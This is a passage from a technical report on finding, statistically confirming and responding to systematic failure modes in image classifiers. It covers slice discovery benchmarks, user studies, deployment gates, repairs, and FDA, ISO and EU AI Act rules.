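| Crayfish in a net labelled "chain-link fence" | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |
| Orange minivan in snow labelled "snowplow", VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 |
| Orange minivan in snow labelled "snowplow", ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |

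None of 30 ordinary photographs of flies was labelled "bee", and none of 30 ordinary photographs of crayfish was labelled "chain-link fence". But the samples are very small. Even if flowers made no difference, both "bee" errors would fall among the flower photographs about one time in four, so this result needs statistical confirmation.

In every row, the mistake was more common on real photographs than on generated pictures. With plain prompts, the ResNet-50 likewise failed on less than 1% of generated flies, crayfish and Persian cats, but on 8% to 18% of ImageNet's test photographs of them. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator draws unusually typical examples. Testing on generated pictures can therefore miss real weaknesses as well as indicate false ones. A developer who tested ConvNeXt-B only on generated minivans would have concluded that snow and orange paint were no problem,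 yet the model mislabelled more than a third of the real ones.

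## How often are the discovered failure modes real?

A slice discovery method returns candidate failure modes even when the model has no systematic failures, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures to check the candidates against. Some researchers therefore build models that fail on known slices and count how many of those slices a method finds. Others ask people to describe the slices a method returns, then test the model on new images that match the descriptions. The best methods do better than looking through a random sample of errors, but they miss many failures and suggest many that aren't real.

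### Planting a failure

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings to test Domino, their clustering method. Each setting has a labelled dataset, a model and at least one known slice on which the model underperforms. The data are everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The team used existing labels to pick a coherent slice, such as one subclass of a broader class, and then altered the data in one of three ways:

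- For a rare slice, the subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- For a correlation slice, the class had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another attribute.
- For a noisy-label slice, 1% to 30% of the subclass had wrong labels.

They trained a network on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was more than ten points lower inside the slice than outside it. A trained network can also have failure modes that nobody planted, and finding those doesn't count toward a method's score. They therefore also simulated models by generating predictions directly, with the errors outside the planted slice scattered at random.

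In each setting, the method forms its slices on one set of images and then assigns new images to them. The score is precision at 10. If the planted slice is "taken at night" and seven of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked images are night scenes, the score is 0.7.

This score is generous because it counts only the ten top-ranked images in the best-matching slice. A method that returned one perfect slice and 24 useless ones would still score 1.

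In a test where every model had a failure to find, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When describing slices of everyday photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. The correct name or a synonym was in the top ten in 49% to 57% of settings.

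Eyuboglu and colleagues then gave several methods the same embeddings, to compare only how they group images. On rare and noisy-label slices of everyday photographs, Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But on correlation slices, a much simpler baseline did better. It made a slice from the images in each cell of the confusion matrix, which counts each combination of correct label and prediction.

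This probably worked because a strong shortcut largely determines which cell each image falls into. If a network recognises collapsed lungs by their chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain. A developer can look through the missed cases without clustering them.

### What makes a failure hard to find

SpotCheck, a benchmark by Plumb and colleagues, uses pictures so simple that the researchers know about every failure. Each picture shows coloured shapes on a plain background, and the model has to decide whether any of them is a square. To plant a failure, the team chose a combination of features, such as a square and a circle, and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label. They built 100 test cases, each with one to three planted failures. The models got nearly all the images in the planted groups wrong and 99% of the other images right.

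Because the list of failures is complete, SpotCheck can measure a method's discovery rate (the share of planted failures it finds) and its false discovery rate (the share of its slices that match no planted failure). A slice matches a planted failure if at least 80% of the slice's images belong to that failure. The method has found the failure if its matching slices together contain at least 80% of the failure's images. So "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" would together count as finding "zebras".

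The team repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder.

| Method | Planted failures found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

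Even with the lower thresholds, the best method found less than half of the failures in photographs. The false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look, because they leave out the cases in which a method found nothing. They also apply only to the shapes. A model trained on photographs may have failures that nobody planted, so a slice that matches no planted failure could still be a real failure.

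When a model had three planted failures instead of one, every method found a smaller share of the failures and returned more false ones. The methods often merged several failures into a single slice. Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks, including the one for Domino, used models with only one planted failure, so those benchmarks' results may be too optimistic.

Narrow failures were also harder to find than broad ones for every method except Spotlight. In photographs, failures on "elephants with people" were harder to find than failures on "zebras". In pictures of shapes, all the methods had trouble finding failures that depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the picture.

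The best method and the best settings for it also depended on these conditions. On photographs, Domino found more than PlaneSpot when the model had a single broad failure, and PlaneSpot found more when the model had several. Two versions of Spotlight with nearly the same average score differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow failures. A developer with a real model has no list of true failures to use for tuning the settings.

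### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Later tests ranked the methods differently. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested four methods on the 886 publicly available settings of Domino's benchmark. The paper's own method, MCSD, came first, followed by Domino. Spotlight came third, with a precision at 10 of 29% to 43% depending on the type of slice. PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, came last, with 18% to 29%.

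Konforti and colleagues compared older methods on four smaller datasets in 2026. These are their precision-at-10 scores for ordinary networks:

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| CelebA portraits | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

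The team's own method, CB-SLICE, scored 0.78 to 1.00 on the same datasets, but only on concept bottleneck models. In all four comparisons, each by a different team, the team's own method did best overall. Developers tend to know how to set up their own method and to choose tests that suit it, so the scores for Domino or Spotlight in other teams' papers are probably a better guide to what a new user can expect.

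The Waterbirds result also shows that precision at 10 can be a poor guide to the rest of a slice. About half of Domino's ten top-ranked images belonged to the true failing group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Zhang and colleagues add that precision at 10 doesn't measure whether a slice's description is right, so they score their descriptions separately.

### Fifteen people describe the slices

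Tests with planted failures can show whether a method finds the right images, but not whether a developer would draw the right conclusion from them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this second question using a network with no planted failures that detected objects in COCO photographs. The study covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, the researchers took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's errors, for a total of 60 slices.

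The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or worked in the field. Each saw 12 slices of 20 images and didn't know which method had produced the slices. For every slice, they wrote a hypothesis about where the model underperformed, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses.

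To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description. They went through the ranking by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, which left 136 to test. They called a hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object.

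| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot, which the same four researchers had developed, didn't win this comparison. The order of the three stayed the same when the researchers tried margins other than 20 points.

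Looking through random errors led to a real failure about a third of the time, and Domino roughly doubled that rate. But more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino's slices, and half of those from PlaneSpot's, described a failure that didn't exist or was smaller than 20 points. Some of these verdicts are probably wrong, because with only 15 matching photographs, the margin of error on the network's accuracy can be as large as 25 points, which is more than the 20-point threshold.

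The study also found that a coherent slice is often not a real failure mode, contrary to a common assumption. The number of images that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Among hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. Participants found these methods' slices easier to describe than random errors, but slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to be real failure modes.

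People who saw the same slice often described it differently. All three participants gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one slice, they all wrote a version of "broccoli on pizza". All three disagreed for 30% of the slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that disagreement could be useful, because a team could discuss several explanations of a slice before testing them.

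The study was small and tested two methods from 2022, and its participants weren't experts on the network or its intended use. Even so, it measured whether the conclusion holds on other images, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

A slice may contain a far higher share of errors than the group it seems to represent. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of all images wrong, and the test set has 200 images taken in snow. If snow makes no difference, the classifier will still get about 60 of those 200 wrong. A method that favours errors can fill a slice with 20 of those 60.

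The classifier does as well on snow as on anything else, but a person who looks at this slice sees 20 snowy images, all misclassified, and could easily conclude that it can't cope with snow. If the 20 images were a random sample of the snowy images, the chance that all of them would be misclassified would be 0.3²⁰, or about one in 30 billion. Anyone who mistakes the slice for a random sample will therefore be very confident in the wrong conclusion.

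Johnson and colleagues think this explains why coherence didn't predict correctness in their study. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same criticism of automated slice discovery. Its tool, SemSlicer, is meant to find every example in a text dataset that matches a given description.

The remedy is to draw a fresh random sample of snow images without looking at the classifier's answers. A sample of 40 would contain about 12 errors. With an error rate p and n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

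margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) = 0.14

The sample therefore suggests an error rate between about 16% and 44%. This is well below the 100% error rate that the slice seemed to show, but the model could still be moderately weak in snow. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 320 images, which a developer may not have for a rare condition.

A search for counterexamples is a quicker first check. In this example, the test set contains 140 snow images that the classifier gets right, and seeing a few dozen of them would make most people doubt the hypothesis. Existing tools tend to retrieve more images like the failures instead, according to Johnson and colleagues. One of their participants wanted to see other images from the dataset to check a hypothesis while forming it. A few counterexamples show that the developer needs to measure the error rate,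 but they don't disprove the failure mode, since a classifier with a 60% error rate in snow would still get 40% of the images right.

SpotCheck can't detect this problem. Its models fail on nearly every image in a planted group, so a slice full of errors accurately represents the group.

### Testing many slices

Even with fresh samples, a developer who tests enough slices will find some that look bad by chance. A test at the 5% level flags one harmless slice in 20 on average, so about five of every 100 harmless slices will appear to be failure modes. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 such tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, if the tests are independent.

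Rule-based searches can involve far more tests than that. As calculated earlier, 40 yes-or-no attributes give 79,040 conditions that use exactly three of them. If none of these conditions affected the model's performance, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 3,950 of them.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 slices, the threshold for each is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But the correction also makes real failures harder to confirm. If a classifier is normally wrong 30% of the time, an uncorrected one-sided test flags a slice of 100 images when its error rate is above about 38%. With the correction, the error rate has to be above about 45%, so the test would usually miss a failure mode with a true error rate of 42%.

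The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices instead of trying to prevent them all. It sorts the m slices by p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the slice were harmless. It then finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and flags the first k slices. If a developer can tolerate one wasted investigation in 20, this is often the better choice.

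Both corrections require the developer to know the number of tests in advance, which is awkward if the search is still going on. Slice Finder, an early tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), instead uses a method called alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds to it for later tests. Slice Finder tests large slices with large effects first and stakes the whole budget on each test, on the assumption that many of the real failures will turn up early.

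None of these corrections is enough if the developer tests a slice on the images that led to its discovery, because the method may have chosen those images for their errors. For example, *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, describes a controlled test in which the search algorithm SliceLine returned a rule with three conditions and an error rate of 95%. The paper treats such rules as candidates, not confirmed findings, and warns that a long rule is not separate evidence that each condition explains the errors.

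### Confirmation on separate X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used both safeguards in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then fitted a simplified version of Domino to about 22,000 X-rays and used it to sort another 22,000 into 15 groups. Finally, they compared each group with the rest of the second set, using Bonferroni's correction.

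Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and ranged from 61% to 92%. Dividing the same X-rays by recorded attributes such as age, race and beam direction gave a range of only 80% to 94%. The differences between the discovered groups are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

Not all of these groups are failure modes, though, because a significant difference can also mean that the network does better. Only five of the groups had an accuracy below the overall 87%, and three of those were at least ten points below it, the margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues use.

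The worst group may not be a real failure mode. Its accuracy was 61%, and its main distinguishing feature was that the network had called almost all of its X-rays positive. The clustering uses the network's predictions, so it can collect positive predictions into one group. The published rates imply that about 58% of all the network's positive predictions were correct, so such a group would have roughly this accuracy even if the patients had nothing else in common. The group's AUC was also low, at 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall, but ranking images correctly is harder when they all have high scores. Separate test data can't solve this problem, because the method also uses the network's predictions to sort the new images.

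Accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. One group, associated with men with a high body mass index, had an above-average accuracy of 89%, but the network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group, compared with 47% overall. Most patients in the group had normal hearts, so the missed cases barely affected accuracy. The 10% figure also needs checking on a sample of such men chosen without regard to the network's predictions.

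Bissoto and colleagues tried to explain the groups using the many attributes recorded with the X-rays. The view and the direction of the beam were most strongly associated with the groups. But some differences remained unexplained. For example, the network detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in another, even though the two groups had similar profiles.

The team also tested the method with two planted cues, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and it formed separate groups for every combination of them. This is a useful check that the method works, but the cues were designed to have a very strong effect on the network.

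### Do the methods work for segmentation?

Most of this evidence comes from models that give one answer per image or per object. When a segmentation model outlines a tumour, its errors are a matter of degree. A common measure is the Dice score,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the region the model marked and B is the correct region. Domino can't use this score directly, because its mixture model expects one correct label and one prediction from a fixed list.

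Size can also distort the comparison. If a model outlines a square region with the right shape and size but one pixel too far to the left, the Dice score is 0.98 for a square 50 pixels wide and 0.80 for one 5 pixels wide. A discovery method could therefore return a slice of small tumours even though the model places their edges as precisely as those of large tumours.

Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *SEG4SEG*, tested whether slice discovery also works for medical segmentation. They categorised the possible sources of systematic error, adapted existing methods, and tested them on four types of controlled failure and two failures from real use, with explicit criteria for success. The adapted methods could identify systematic errors without manual annotations. This is good evidence that the approach can work, but two real cases are too few to estimate how often it would.

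Earlier work on driving scenes supports the same conclusion. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looked for recurring confusions between classes, such as repeatedly labelling pedestrians as parking meters, and found coherent errors of this kind in two advanced segmentation models. Looking for confusions between classes makes the task more like classification, since each error has one correct label and one wrong one. It would not reveal errors in an object's outline, such as consistently leaving out the feet of pedestrians that the model otherwise recognises.

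### Failures that remain unfound

No benchmark measures how many of a real model's failure modes a method has missed. Domino's benchmark counts only planted slices, and the user study tested only hypotheses that somebody had formed. SpotCheck has a complete list of failures, but only because its pictures vary in a few ways. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody could list every coherent group in a collection of real photographs and check the model on each.

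*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* notes that benchmarks based on existing labels may overlook failures that the labels don't describe. When a method returns a slice that matches no known group, the benchmark can't show whether the slice is a new discovery or a mistake. Konforti and colleagues could assess such slices only by looking at examples.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data. They also say that embeddings trained on images and text from the web might make failures on underrepresented groups harder to find.

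Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one failure mode often reduced a model's performance on others. A developer who retrains a classifier to handle snow might therefore increase its errors in fog, and wouldn't notice unless someone tested it on foggy images.

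## When should a failure mode delay or limit deployment?

Once a developer has confirmed a failure mode on new images, they can accept it and warn users, repair the model, restrict the system to conditions in which it works, or withhold the system. Some of these options can be combined. For example, a developer might release a bicycle classifier for daytime use while collecting more night photographs to repair it.

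### What the decision depends on

The decision depends on how often the condition occurs in use, how much worse the model does, how serious an error is and whether someone would catch it. A simple estimate covers everything except seriousness:

uncaught errors = N × f × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of images the system processes, f is the share that fall in the slice, e is the error rate on the slice, and c is the share of errors that someone catches in time.

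Suppose the bicycle classifier processes 10,000 photographs, a tenth of them taken at night. It gets 40% of the night photographs wrong, which is 400 mistakes. If a city uses it to count cyclists, nobody checks the individual answers and all 400 mistakes go uncaught. The city could still reasonably accept the failure mode, because planners who know about it can adjust the totals. A bus company could not reasonably accept it in a system that warns drivers about cyclists before a turn. Even if the drivers notice 95% of the mistakes, 20 go uncaught, and any of them could kill someone. If the classifier's error rate at night were the same as in daylight, 1.1%, fewer than one mistake would go uncaught.

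The value of f has to come from data from real use. Only about a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the CXR-14 test set had no chest drain, but in an emergency department nearly all of them could lack one, because most patients there haven't been treated yet.

It is easy to overestimate c because people and models often find the same images hard. For example, radiologists may catch fewer of the model's errors on small untreated pneumothoraces than on other cases. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing the user and the device together when the user makes the final decision. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes reader studies that compare doctors' performance with and without the device. A developer could run such a study on the failing slice alone.

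An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 also covers seriousness and human oversight. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. The paper is about generative AI, but both factors apply equally to a classifier.

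Withholding a system also has downsides. If bus drivers would otherwise get no warnings, a system that misses 40% of cyclists at night could still prevent accidents, provided drivers don't look less carefully because they trust it.

### Writing a deployment gate

A deployment gate is a condition that a model must meet before release or wider use. A gate for one slice needs a maximum error rate, a confidence level, and a rule for deciding which images belong to the slice without looking at the model's answers. It also needs the number of test images and permitted mistakes to be fixed in advance. For the chest-drain failure, it could read: "On 124 randomly chosen X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, all new to the developer, the model misses at most two." Passing would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. False alarms would need a separate gate, with X-rays of healthy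 lungs.

The numbers come from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is e, the probability of at most k mistakes on n independent images is

P = Σ C(n, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, P must be no more than 0.05 when e = 0.05. With no mistakes allowed, the condition is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. It fails at 58 images (0.051) and holds at 59 (0.048). With one mistake allowed, the condition is

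0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and the smallest n that meets it is 93. The table gives the number of images for other limits, all at 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A 95% confidence level means that a model whose true error rate is 5% or more will pass the test at most one time in 20, but it doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 5%.

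The smallest test also blocks many good models. A model with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting all 59 images right. Its chance of passing rises to 44% with 93 images and one mistake allowed, and to 70% with 181 images and four mistakes allowed. A developer who can collect more images should therefore plan a larger test.

Starting with 59 images and extending the test to 93 if the model makes one mistake gives it two chances to pass, so a model with a 5% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time. Reusing images is a worse problem, because the developer may have chosen or adjusted the model to do well on them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate of robustness that is valid only on data that played no part in the search for shortcuts.

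The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. Photographs from one bus ride share the same street, weather and camera, so the model may get all of them right or all of them wrong. If each ride supplies m photographs and the correlation between mistakes on the same ride is ρ, a rough correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten photographs per ride and a correlation of 0.5, 59 photographs are worth only about 11 independent ones.

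If a model must pass gates on several slices to be released, the developer doesn't need the Bonferroni correction described earlier, because a model that is too weak on one slice still has at most a 5% chance of passing that gate. But each added gate makes a good model more likely to fail. A model with a 70% chance of passing each of ten independent gates has only a 3% chance of passing them all, so it makes sense to reserve strict gates for the slices where errors do serious harm.

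### Slices too rare to clear

Some slices are so rare that a developer can't collect enough images. If one street photograph in 10,000 shows fog, it would take about 590,000 photographs to get 59 foggy ones. With only ten, a perfect score is weak evidence, because the highest error rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

Ten images can be enough to reveal a failure. A model with a 5% error rate would make three or more mistakes on ten images only about 1% of the time, so three mistakes on ten images taken in fog are strong evidence that a model's error rate in fog is above 5%. A sample this small can therefore justify not deploying the model in fog, but it can't show that the model is safe there.

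To get a larger sample, hospitals can pool their rare cases, and a car maker can send test vehicles to foggy places. Merging fog, snow and heavy rain into one "poor visibility" slice also produces a larger sample, but good results in rain could then hide failures in fog. Good results on generated pictures aren't enough to clear a slice, because the model can still fail on real photographs, as happened with the orange minivans in snow.

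If none of this produces enough images, the developer can exclude the condition, have a person check every image in the slice, or release the model and state how little is known. The FDA's draft guidance is compatible with the last option. It recommends a sample large enough for a statistical conclusion only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, and "reasonable numbers of patients" for other subgroups. It also suggests telling users when the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease.

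### Repairing the model

Collecting more images of the failing kind, or giving existing ones more weight in training, fixes the failure only if the developer has identified its cause. Failures on dark images, for example, may be caused by blur or wrong labels instead of darkness.

Developers can also train for the worst group instead of the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, solves

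min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ | g]

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group and ℓ for the loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. It needs to know which group each training image belongs to.

Improving a model on its worst group can make it worse elsewhere. Suppose a second bicycle classifier misclassifies 6% of daylight photographs and 15% of night ones. On the original 1,000 photographs, it does much better than the first classifier on the worst group, the night photographs, but it makes 69 mistakes in total instead of 50, and 54 of them are in daylight.

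### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

A repair can also make a model rely more on a different misleading cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has two misleading cues: a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, so only 0.25% had both an unusual background and an unusual object.

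The team trained networks with group DRO, using labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows average accuracy on images with the same mix of cues as the training data, then the drop, in percentage points, on each unusual group.

| Labels used in training | Average accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
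| Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Training with background labels mostly fixed the background problem, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object and a typical background fell from about 86% to 69%. Accuracy on the worst group, where both cues were unusual, rose from about 28% to 40%, so a developer who checked only that group would consider the repair a success and miss the drop. Training with labels for both cues reduced all three gaps but lowered average accuracy by six points.

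Alavi explains this pattern with a simplified linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct answer. For example, the car itself might contribute 2, the background 1.5 and the object 3, with a minus sign whenever a cue points to the wrong type of car. The classifier is right when the total is above zero.

| Group | Before repair | After removing reliance on the background |
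|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Unusual background | 2 − 1.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Unusual object | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both cues unusual | 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Before the repair, the classifier got the "unusual object" group right because the usual background just outweighed the unusual object. Without the background cue, it gets this group wrong, even though the lowest total has risen from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing a cue never reduces accuracy on the worst group but can reduce it on others. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy.

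The model classifies every group correctly once the evidence from the car outweighs all the remaining cues combined. Removing the object cue alone would achieve this, because the car's evidence (2) would exceed that of the remaining cues (1.5). So in theory, it makes sense to repair the strongest shortcut first. Real networks may be more complicated. On UrbanCars, for example, training with object labels doubled the background gap.

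Li and colleagues' own method avoided the trade-off better. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and combines the layers' outputs according to which alteration a new image most resembles. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. But the developer has to know all the shortcuts in advance.

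Editing training images is also risky, because a program meant to change only the background may alter the car too. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 otherwise perfect training examples reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group to zero. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting every example exactly, made the model less sensitive to such mistakes.

### Testing the repaired model again

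Because of these side effects, a repaired model has to pass every gate, including those the old model passed. The developer needs new images to retest the failing slice, having already used the old ones to find the failure, confirm it or retrain the model.

For the rest of the test data, the developer can run the old and new models on the same images and count only those where one is right and the other wrong. If b images became wrong and c became right, McNemar's test computes

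z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the repaired model misclassifies 30 daylight photographs that it used to classify correctly, and correctly classifies 10 that it used to get wrong, z = 20 / √40 = 3.2. A value above about 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the repair has probably made the model worse in daylight. This comparison becomes less reliable if the developer keeps adjusting the model to the same images. The FDA's draft guidance recommends keeping test data hidden from developers and recording any differences between the tested and released versions.

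A company may also need permission to release a repaired model. For medical devices in the United States, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how to get that permission in advance. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A manufacturer that expects to add training data for weak subgroups could include that change in the plan, along with the tests the new version must pass.

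### Restricting the system's use

A driving system's operational design domain (the conditions under which it is meant to work) can specify road types, speeds, weather and lighting. If a detector fails at night, the manufacturer can limit the system to daytime. A medical device's intended use can similarly specify the patients, the type of scan and the compatible machines. The FDA warns in draft guidance that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients and narrow its intended population.

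A restriction works best when it targets the cause of the errors. In the earlier version of the bicycle example, blur caused most of the mistakes at night:

| Restriction | Photographs given up | Errors on the rest | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| No night photographs | 100 | 10 of 900 | 1.1% |
| No blurred photographs | 60 | 5 of 940 | 0.5% |

Excluding blurred photographs restricts use less than excluding night photographs, and leaves fewer errors. But an operator can exclude night photographs using a clock, while excluding blurred ones requires the system to check each image as it arrives. The next section covers such checks.

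Some failure modes depend on inputs that the developer can't restrict. If a pedestrian detector does worse on some skin or clothing colours, a car maker can keep the system off certain roads but can't control who crosses the street. The maker would have to repair the detector, add another sensor, limit the car to a speed at which late detection is harmless, or withhold the system.

Other restrictions would remove the reason for using the system. A collapsed-lung detector restricted to patients with a chest drain couldn't find new cases. If the detector is meant to find them, the only reasonable choices are to repair it or withhold it.

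### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's systems work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. For example, a detector might miss pedestrians in low sunlight. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the developer's task is to reduce both known and unknown hazards. Slice discovery fits this scheme well because it turns unknown hazards into known ones.

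ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. Gannamaneni and colleagues cite it among several works on AI safety that stress complete, high-quality data, usually defined by an operational design domain. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and manufacturers have to set and justify their own limits on risk.

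### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, but those duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was late technical standards.

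Several of the duties concern known weaknesses. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance on specific groups of people. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, so disclosing a dangerous weakness would not be enough. Article 10, as the law firm CMS summarises it, requires training and test data to have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the system will be used.

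The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a maximum error rate for a slice. The think-tank paper *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2025) discusses how to apply this requirement as one of the law's open questions.

The amending law also makes it easier to look for some failures. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amending law extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

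Some vision systems will not fall under the full set of duties. Separate vehicle-approval law governs cars. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

### US medical device rules

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month. Even the final version won't be binding, and "should" in FDA guidance means "recommended".

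The draft recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and breaking it down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. It also recommends that the labelling describe "all known limitations", so a manufacturer would be expected to disclose any failure mode it has confirmed. The list of subgroups includes "other relevant confounding factors" but doesn't mention treatments such as chest drains. A company that checked only the named subgroups could follow most of the advice and still miss the best-known failure in chest X-ray classification.

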